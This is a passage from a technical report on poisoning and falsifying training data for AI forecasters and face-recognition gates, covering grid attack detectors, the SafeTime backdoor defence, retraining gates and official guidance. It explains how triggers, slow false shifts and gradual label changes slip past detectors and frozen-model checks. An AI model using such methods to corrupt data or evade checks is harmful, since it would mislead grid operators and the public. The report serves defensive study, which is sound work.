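Small falsifications are even harder to tell from benign faults. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to readings that are about as small as meter noise but shift the estimated state considerably. Its method rescales the readings while preserving the physical relations between them, and it exposed attacks that four common detectors missed. The paper describes its attacker as a worst case, with plenty of clean historical data and the ability to change any reading.

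### Slow attacks and slow drift

Hoque and colleagues also tested how quickly an attacker can introduce a physically consistent error, using two detectors. One predicted the next state from recent ones and raised an alarm when its accumulated prediction errors grew too large. The other learned which combinations of voltages normally occur together. Loads across a region are correlated, so six dimensions described most of the variation in the 27 unknowns. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, with both set to a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

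| Speed of the false shift, per step | 14 nodes, prediction | 14 nodes, usual combinations | 118 nodes, prediction | 118 nodes, usual combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

A detector that follows recent values treats a slow attack as drift. The second detector does better because it measures how unusual the grid's state is, however gradually it changed. But a large new data centre would also create voltage combinations that the old records do not contain. The simulated loads were also simpler than real ones. After an alarm from either detector, the operator would still have to find out whether the grid itself had changed.

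### Can a classifier tell attacks from disturbances?

Researchers have trained classifiers to tell attacks from benign faults, often using a collection of records from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to *FedDiSC* (2023), which used the collection, the records hold 128 features from four instruments on a simulated power system connected to real hardware. The attacks include false data injection and false commands to disconnect lines. *PTMTD* (2026) counts 78,377 samples after cleaning and notes that the test system contains no solar or battery inverters. The collection is suited to determining whether a short circuit or a false command has just opened a line, but it is little help in determining why a load archive has run 3% low for months.

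*Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* sets the task of separating attacks from natural events in these records. This is more informative than separating normal from abnormal, because a detector that flags every disturbance would fail. In *Centralized Dynamic State Estimation Algorithm for Detecting and Distinguishing Faults*, Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025) instead tested rival explanations against a physical model of a small grid. Their algorithm separated physical faults from cyberattacks in real-time simulations.

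High scores on such tasks can be misleading because of data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training. Two measurements taken half a second apart are nearly identical. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can score well by matching the test measurement to its neighbour. *FedDiSC* set aside 30% of its records for testing, and the reliability of that test depends on whether neighbouring records were kept in the same set.

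Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on another public dataset, which pairs network traffic with electrical measurements in 1,529 half-second windows. Each window was either normal or belonged to one of five kinds of attack. The score is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. It combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct for each class, then averages over the six classes.

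| How the researchers divided the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 0.96 |
| Whole blocks of time kept together | 0.93 |
| Train on the past, test on the next block, eight times | 0.88 |
| Train on the first 75%, test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Keeping neighbours together lowered the score by 0.03. The researchers attribute most of the remaining drop to conditions that changed during the recordings. All five model types scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower on the eight forward-looking tests than on the shuffle. The model that made most use of past windows fell furthest, from 0.99 to 0.87. On the forward-looking tests, the four best types differed by only 0.03, so the choice of test affected scores more than the choice of model.

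Even 0.88 is probably too high. Each attack in the dataset comes from a separate recording session, so a classifier can learn to recognise the session instead of the attack. Hoque and colleagues found that their model relied most on the number and total size of network packets, which could reflect background traffic as easily as an attack. The dataset also contains no storms, short circuits or failed sensors, so it can be used to test whether a detector separates attacks from normal operation, but not from faults.

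The type of evidence limits detection more than the type of model does. On the simulated 14-node network, the researchers compared detectors that used only network traffic, only the physical misfit, or both, each with about 6% false alarms.

| Attack | Network traffic | Physical misfit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts messages but leaves readings true | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Changes readings without knowledge of the grid | 6% | 99% | 100% |
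| Changes readings consistently with the physics | 6% | 7% | 6% |

The values of 6% and 7% are no better than chance. On recorded traffic from real control equipment, a detector that used only network-level data caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a reported value. It missed most of the changed values because it did not check the contents of messages.

### SafeTime and the shared change in the labels

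SafeTime, which Obioma and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for backdoors in a forecaster's training data before any training takes place. It starts from something an attacker cannot avoid. In the earlier notation, the label is Y = Y₀ + T × Δ, with T = 1 after a trigger and Δ the attacker's change. A model trained on squared error learns the average label for each history X, which after a trigger is

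E[Y | X, T = 1] = E[Y₀ | X, T = 1] + E[Δ | X, T = 1]

The first term on the right is the forecast without poisoning, so the backdoor must be the second term, the average change in the labels. If that average is zero, the model learns no backdoor.

If the road sensor normally counts 300 vehicles and an attacker wants a forecast of 400, the false labels can vary, for example 370, 430, 390 and 410, but their average must stay near 400. Training averages out the variation, but the increase of 100 remains. Each additional poisoned example makes the shift in the forecast more reliable but gives the defender more evidence. This relationship between the forecast and the average label is exact for squared error. With other loss functions, the false labels must shift a different kind of average, such as the median.

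A defender does not know where the triggers are, and honest traffic repeats itself too. SafeTime therefore compares suspicious moments with the same time on other days:

excess repetition = match at the suspicious times − average match at the same times on other days

Suppose the readings around a dozen suspicious moments have an average correlation of 0.9 with a common shape. If readings at the same times on other days have an average correlation of 0.8 with it, the shape is probably part of the daily routine. If their average is only 0.1, the time of day does not explain why the shape repeats. SafeTime draws the other days at random 200 times to estimate how much the comparison varies by chance.

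The program first picks out movements that are unusual for their time of day, so it ignores the normal morning rush. It then tests for patterns that several channels share and for patterns that recur within one channel. When it tests a channel in a group, it builds the common shape from the other members only, so that the channel is not compared with its own data. It then subtracts whatever it can predict from the unsuspected channels and checks whether the pattern remains.

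For each flagged channel, SafeTime replaces all the labels with estimates calculated from the unflagged channels but leaves the histories unchanged. A history that contains the trigger is then paired with an ordinary future, which breaks the link without anyone having to find the trigger.

### How well SafeTime worked

Obioma and colleagues tested six types of forecaster on three sets of road data, one of weather and one of electricity use. Against BackTime and the delayed-activation attack, SafeTime flagged 2,759 of 2,765 attacked channels, or 99.8%. The table gives the attacks' effect as the share of triggered forecasts closer to the attacker's target than to the truth, minus the same share for forecasts without the trigger.

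| Training data | BackTime | Delayed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no defence | 0.644 | 0.185 |
| Poisoned, with SafeTime | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Never poisoned | 0.115 | 0.207 |

The last row is not zero because the trigger's false readings distort even an honest model's forecasts. By this measure, the delayed attack added nothing to that effect. SafeTime's figures are lower than the honest model's, probably because its training data pair the trigger with normal futures, which trains the model to ignore it. TimeGuard, the earlier defence that also works without clean data, left effects of 0.181 and 0.211.

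SafeTime also reduced the ordinary forecast error by an average of 8.0% under BackTime and 3.9% under the delayed attack, because it removed false labels that were harming the forecasts. Detection and relabelling typically took one to 13 minutes on a single processor core.

The researchers then gave an attacker full knowledge of the program and the chance to test falsified data against it. SafeTime still flagged 351 of 352 attacked channels, missing only one electricity customer's channel. When the attacker poisoned only this channel and left the other 95 in that dataset alone, the effect was 0.542 before the defence and 0.495 after it.

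### False flags and assumptions

On the original data, with no attack, SafeTime flagged 16 of 1,177 channels, including 8 of the 21 weather channels. Its thresholds nominally allow about a 0.3% chance of any false flag in a dataset, yet four of the five clean datasets had at least one. The researchers say the thresholds do not guarantee an error rate, and these results confirm it. On the clean weather data, unnecessary relabelling raised the forecast error by 4.4% on average and by 37% for one forecaster. On the other datasets, the average error rose by at most 0.22%.

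A flag from SafeTime does not prove that a backdoor exists. In one test, the researchers kept the repeated trigger but removed the shared change in the labels, and SafeTime still flagged all 107 channels, although the effect was only about 0.02. It might therefore also flag a harmless event that recurs at irregular times and disturbs several sensors together, such as the restart of a shared gateway.

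SafeTime assumes that the attacked channels are a minority and that the other channels can predict them. On the road and electricity data, the remaining channels typically explained 93% to 98% of a channel's variation, but for four of the 21 weather channels they explained less than half. When BackTime poisoned half the channels, SafeTime still found nearly all the poisoned ones in every case but one. In that case, it found only one of the 160 poisoned channels, and the backdoor remained almost intact.

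These assumptions suit a road authority with hundreds of sensors or a utility with many meters, but they fit a single series of total system load badly because there are no other channels from which to rebuild the labels. SafeTime would also miss a steady 3% error in every hour, since it is designed to detect movements that stand out from the daily pattern.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a utility has a million channels and attackers have corrupted one in 10,000, or 100 in all. A detector that catches 99% of them finds 99. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest channels, it produces 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

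99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. A second check of the same quality, applied only to the flagged channels, keeps 98 of the attacked ones and about 100 of the honest ones. Now about half of the alarms are real. A third would raise the share to 99%.

This improvement depends on the checks being independent. If one in ten false alarms has a cause that makes both checks wrong, such as a clock change, about 1,090 false alarms remain after the second check and only 8% of the remaining alarms are real. Two programs that examine the same archive are more likely to be wrong for the same reason than two separately owned meters are.

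The example has so far treated every channel that is not under attack as healthy, but some will have real faults. Suppose one channel in 100 is faulty, and both checks detect abnormal data of any kind. After two checks, the list contains about 9,800 faulty channels, 98 attacked ones and 99 healthy ones. Attacked channels again make up 1% of the list, although almost every channel on it does have wrong data. Further checks of the same kind will not raise that share much. The operator needs a check that flags attacks but not faults, such as a search for changes to the archive that have no matching work order.

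Staff time is also limited. At a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the detector that Hoque and colleagues ran on real control traffic would raise about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. They warn that operators could stop paying attention to it.

### An order of investigation

When a forecast or match rate worsens, the operator has to preserve evidence first, because repairs can destroy it. The operator can then run simple checks that rule out many causes, and leave the question of intent until the facts are clearer.

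1. Pause automatic retraining and template updates. Copy the archive, the current and previous models and the access logs before anyone corrects anything. If the forecast affects which power stations run, switch to a simpler method or a manual forecast in the meantime.

2. Confirm that performance has really changed. For a forecast, look at the signed error as well as the MAPE, and rerun the model with the weather that actually occurred. For a gate, separate false rejects from false accepts, and check whether the mix of passengers or the threshold has changed.

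3. Run the previous model on today's inputs. If it performs well, suspect the new model, its software or its training data. If it performs just as badly, suspect the live inputs or a real change in demand or appearance.

4. Find out when the problem began and where it occurs. Compare the date with software releases, retraining, meter replacements, clock changes and camera work. List the affected channels, hours, gates or people and look for equipment that they share.

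5. Search for the simple faults: repeated values, zeros, round-number factors and readings shifted by an hour. Correct a copy of the data and see whether the error disappears. A fault that explains only part of the error is not the whole answer.

6. Compare the suspect records with something that a different organisation or instrument holds. For load, this could be a second meter or the power balance of the surrounding network. For a face, staff can check the person's document and take a new photograph. If several captures have pulled a template towards one other person, the direction test described earlier can show it. If the independent records agree with the suspect ones, concept drift becomes the leading explanation.

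7. Where records disagree, follow individual values from the device through the network to the archive and find the point at which they change. Bring in the security team at this stage, or sooner if the logs show an unexplained login or edit.

8. Ask who made each change, with what authority and who gained from it. Inspect meters on site, interview the staff whose accounts appear in the logs and compare the timing with bills, trades or building entries. If the evidence remains inconclusive, record the cause as unknown, restore the labels from the independent record, retrain the model and change the passwords anyway.

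## Controls on data and labels, and what official guidance asks

An operator can restore corrupted labels only if it has kept a correct copy elsewhere. The table lists organisational controls that make corruption harder to carry out or easier to repair.

| Control | What it stops or exposes | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and logged records | Changes in transit or in the archive | Tampered meters, dishonest staff with valid access | Managing keys, slower repairs |
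| Separate custody of inputs and labels | One intruder changing both | Attacks on labels alone | A second system and staff to reconcile the two |
| Reference meters or verified identities | Steady bias, wrong names | Errors outside the checked sample | Equipment, inspections, staff time |
| Delay and review before retraining | False data that someone finds in time | False data that nobody notices | An out-of-date model |
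| Comparison with a frozen older model | Large shifts in the forecast | Backdoors, and errors the old model shares | Keeping a second model running |
| Rollback | Continued use of a poisoned model | Harm already done, false live inputs | Storage, rehearsals, lower accuracy |

### Signatures and separate custody

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a record, and it changes if anyone alters the record. A digital signature ties the code to the holder of a secret key. The most detailed official advice on using them is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend that organisations sign the original data, require anyone who changes a record to sign the change, and keep every version in a ledger. If the database fails its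 certificate check before a training run, the operator should cancel the run and audit the data.

A digital signature shows that a record has not changed since it was signed, but not that the record was accurate. If the altered meters in Puerto Rico had signed their readings, the false readings would still have had valid signatures.

Suppliers of face images may have a related problem if they gather pictures from the web. Some large public image collections are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures it hosted. NSA and its partners estimate that controlling enough links to poison a collection effectively often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the publisher of a collection provides a hash of every picture, users of the collection can discard any that have changed.

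Privacy rules can make it harder to trace bad data to its source. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a scenario in which a neighbourhood device adds up households' consumption, forwards only the total and deletes the individual readings. ENISA acknowledges that anonymised data slow later forensic investigations. If one of 200 similar homes reports half its true consumption, the total falls by only 0.25%, too little for anyone to notice. ENISA therefore recommends a first check for abnormal values before the device combines the readings.

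Separate custody of inputs and labels matters most against backdoors, which need both a trigger in the history and a false future in the labels. If an operator takes its inputs from live telemetry and its labels from settlement metering, an intruder who can edit only the telemetry can plant the trigger but not the false future. The model then learns to ignore the trigger, much as it did after SafeTime's relabelling. Access to the settlement data alone would still let an intruder bias the forecast for cold evenings, because cold weather already occurs in the inputs.

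For face recognition, the equivalent is to have one employee check the identity document and another approve the link between the name and the photograph. That roughly doubles the staff time for each enrolment.

### Reference meters and verified identities

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard performance metrics. A corrupted archive also makes those metrics unreliable, so the operator needs some labels that an intruder in the archive cannot access.

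Verified clean records could come from a small group of meters that staff inspect, seal and read through a separate channel. The operator should keep the list of meters confidential, because an attacker who knew it could avoid tampering with them. The operator could also use these records to run the older backdoor defences that partly worked in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, since those defences need verified clean data.

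For a gate with 10,000 enrolled passengers, staff could check 300 randomly chosen people against their documents each year. If 1% of the enrolments were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 5%. If only one were false, the chance of finding it would be 3%. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find widespread fraud but not a single intruder.

### A retraining gate with numbers

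A retraining gate is a set of tests that a new model must pass before it replaces the current one. Suppose the operator of a 40 GW system retrains its load forecast every month and worries most about cold evenings. It has a separately held reference record for 100 cold-evening hours. It also keeps a frozen model that it trained a year ago, on data that staff have since checked. The gate has four rules:

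1. Every new or changed record has a valid signature, and every correction has a work order.
2. The archive's average load for the 100 hours is within 0.4% of the reference average.
3. Measured against the reference record, the new model's average error is no larger than the frozen model's.
4. If the two models' average forecasts for those hours differ by more than 3%, a forecaster reviews the new model before release.

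The 0.4% limit comes from ordinary meter noise. If the two records typically differ by 1% in any one hour and the differences are independent, their average over 100 hours varies by about

1% / √100 = 0.1%

The limit is four times as large, so noise alone would exceed it about once in 16,000 retrainings. If one set of meters always reads slightly higher than the other, the operator has to subtract that constant gap first.

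In the table, the true load is 40 GW. The frozen model forecasts 39.2 GW because demand has grown by about 2% since it was trained. The intruder has stolen an employee's account and attached plausible work orders, so the first rule flags nothing.

| Situation | Archive | Reference | Frozen model | New model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40.0 GW | 40.0 GW | 39.2 GW | 40.0 GW | Released |
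| Archive lowered by 6% | 37.6 GW | 40.0 GW | 39.2 GW | 37.6 GW | Rejected by rules 2 and 3 |
| Archive and reference lowered by 6% | 37.6 GW | 37.6 GW | 39.2 GW | 37.6 GW | Sent for review by rule 4 |
| Archive and reference lowered by 2% | 39.2 GW | 39.2 GW | 39.2 GW | 39.2 GW | Released, 0.8 GW too low |

When the gate rejects a model, the operator has to keep using an older, frozen one. Its forecast is 0.8 GW too low, a third of the poisoned model's 2.4 GW error. Staff could also add the missing 2% by hand.

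An intruder might lower the archived evening demand figures by a further 0.3% before each retraining. Each new model would then differ from the previous month's by only 0.3%, so comparing successive models would reveal little. Comparison with the reference record would expose the change at the second retraining, when the gap reached 0.6%. If the frozen model were the only comparison, the review would not be triggered until the seventeenth month, because real growth in demand would hide part of the false decline. By then the forecast would be about 2 GW too low.

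A backdoored model would probably pass the gate, since the 100 hours are unlikely to contain the trigger. Finding a backdoor requires searching the whole training set, as SafeTime does.

### Quick or slow retraining

Frequent retraining keeps a model's forecasts close to real demand but also brings in false labels sooner. Suppose demand grows steadily by 3% a year and someone adds false labels to the archive. Staff discover them after 60 days and immediately retrain on corrected data. The table compares four retraining schedules, assuming each new model matches the most recent labels it is allowed to use.

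| Schedule | Largest error from real growth | Average time the false labels affect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, labels used at once | 0.06% | 56 days |
| Weekly, labels held for 30 days | 0.3% | 26 days |
| Weekly, labels held for 60 days | 0.55% | None |
| Yearly, labels used at once | 3% | 5 days |

When growth is steady, holding labels for 60 days reduces accuracy only slightly and gives staff time to find the false ones. Retraining yearly gives nearly as much protection, because the false labels reach the model in only about one case in six, but the forecast can fall 3% behind. The holding period would reduce accuracy far more after an abrupt change, such as the closure of a large factory, because the forecast would not reflect the change for two months.

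The delay helps only if somebody examines the data while it is held. It has to run from the last change to a record, not from the date of the reading, or an intruder could edit last winter's readings and have them used within a week.

Known incidents support caution about rapid updating. NIST lists the Gmail and VirusTotal cases along with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 after it had learned from Twitter users for less than a day. In all three, the attackers relied on the models being updated continuously.

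A predictable retraining date is also a weakness, because an attacker who knows it only needs a false record to go undetected until then. For public websites that publish regular snapshots of their content, NSA and its partners recommend freezing edits before each snapshot for long enough that reviewers can check them. A grid operator could similarly freeze its archive and review changes before each retraining.

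A compromise is to retrain the main model rarely and adjust its forecasts with a small correction based on recent load. If the operator caps the correction at 1%, false data can move a 40 GW forecast by at most 0.4 GW between full retrainings. After a real shock, a person would have to raise the cap.

### Going back to a known good state

To undo a poisoned retraining, an operator needs the earlier model, the software that ran it and a copy of the data from before the corruption. Keeping only last month's version is not enough, since an intruder may have had access to the archive for longer. Storing old load data is cheap, but keeping old face pictures may conflict with rules on deleting personal data. If a system still has the original enrolment picture, staff can use it to rebuild a template that later captures have corrupted, but this does not help if the enrolment itself was false.

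CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers AI in the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies advise operators to define a known good state and to set thresholds at which they will return to a system without AI. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills this requires. Manual forecasting therefore works as a fallback only if forecasters still practise it.

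### What the official documents ask

| Document | Main request concerning corrupted data | Does it bind operators? |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2023 | Check readings at several points, combine models and audit data sources | No, it is for information |
| NIST, 2025 | Restrict access, clean the data and record where they came from | No |
| NSA and partners, May 2025 | Sign data and changes, and check new data before training | No |
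| CISA and partners, December 2025 | Monitor AI systems, keep people involved and prepare a fallback | No, it describes all action as voluntary |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, where appropriate | Yes, for high-risk systems |

ENISA's report is the most relevant to load forecasting, and it describes the drawbacks of most of its controls. For example, it proposes combining several models trained on different years of data, but warns that older years make the forecast less accurate. If five models are each trained on a different year, and the labels for one year are 10% low, their average forecast falls by about 2%. But if a meter was tampered with throughout all five years, every model learns the error.

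ENISA also suggests replacing a week of summer weather with winter weather and treating the model as possibly poisoned if its forecasts hardly change. This proposal is weaker because a backdoored forecaster responds normally to weather until the trigger appears, so it would pass the test.

NIST is more open about the limits of defences. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and notes that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. Nguyen and colleagues later found that older defences mostly failed on road data, which fits this assessment. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

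NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in data probably indicate drift and abrupt ones probably indicate an attack. This advice needs qualification. One of their own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, is abrupt. Attacks can also be slow, as Hoque and colleagues' attacks on grid measurements are, so an operator who followed the rule could dismiss gradual falsification as ordinary change.

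The same agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples if there are only a few. But in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, adding clean data of the same kind strengthened a backdoor, so this advice is safer for general errors than for hidden triggers.

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the NSA document but only "encouraged" infrastructure operators to review it. CISA and its partners also acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office and business computing rather than industrial control.

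### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to protect them against attempts to manipulate the training data, and it names data poisoning. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, but the Act does not prescribe signatures, reference meters or a retraining gate. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, as can happen when a biometric system updates its templates.

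Many of the systems discussed here may fall outside these duties. AI for electricity supply or road traffic counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, and an ordinary load forecast may not be one. The Act lists remote biometric identification, such as a watchlist search in a station, as high-risk, but exempts systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller with a passport.

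The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, including biometrics and critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Developers should take the date from the current consolidated text, which includes later amendments.

### Current work in the grid sector

American proposals are mostly about general resilience. In their December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues compare the spread of AI with utilities' move to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which created security problems that utilities still struggle with. In recommendations that have no legal force, they urge federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations to act now, before AI is so deeply embedded that correcting mistakes becomes prohibitively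 expensive.

CSIS proposes that NIST adapt its voluntary risk framework to load forecasting and other grid uses, and work with the energy department, the federal energy regulator and industry on standards for validating AI tools. It also favours test environments and backup systems. Such standards could give a retraining gate official backing, but only if they covered the data as well as the model's accuracy.

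The US National Academies scheduled a public workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 October 2026. Saman Zonouz, a member of its planning committee, said in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) that the aim should be a grid that keeps operating safely even when an AI system fails or is compromised. His laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can mislead AI systems.

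The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, also makes resilience a central aim. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. It is about attackers who use AI against industrial equipment, so it bears only indirectly on poisoned training data.

### How many operators follow such controls

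The available surveys do not measure how many energy and transport operators check their training labels. According to Cisco, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* found that 37% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. That survey covered organisations in general, and a company could have such a process without checking its training labels.

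The International Energy Agency's survey of grid operators, which CSIS cites, found that 70% use AI for asset management and planning, far more than use it in daily operations. Neither survey shows how many operators sign their meter data, hold back new labels or keep a frozen model. Auditing operators' last three retraining records would be more informative than a questionnaire.

### Do existing safeguards already suffice?

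There is a good case that a grid operator needs little beyond ordinary cybersecurity and experienced staff. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. Restricting access to the archive is ordinary security work, and NIST also recommends it as a defence against targeted poisoning. Dispatchers and forecasters can correct a strange forecast, and reserves cover moderate errors. Operators in the International Energy Agency's survey also preferred to use AI for advice and leave the decision to a person.

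The main reply is that false data can arrive through authorised channels. A householder can tamper with a meter, a supplier can send false data, and a visitor can wear a disguise in front of a camera, all without breaking into the operator's network. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) adds that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their control systems. Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

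Human reviewers are also much less likely to catch a small, steady error than a large one. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances to intervene in time.

The case for existing safeguards is strongest for a system-wide load forecast that staff review every day and independent meters can check. The forecast's operator could add a frozen model and a comparison with settlement data at modest cost. The case is much weaker for an unattended face-recognition gate that updates its own templates, or for household forecasts that control batteries automatically, because no dispatcher sees those decisions before they take effect.
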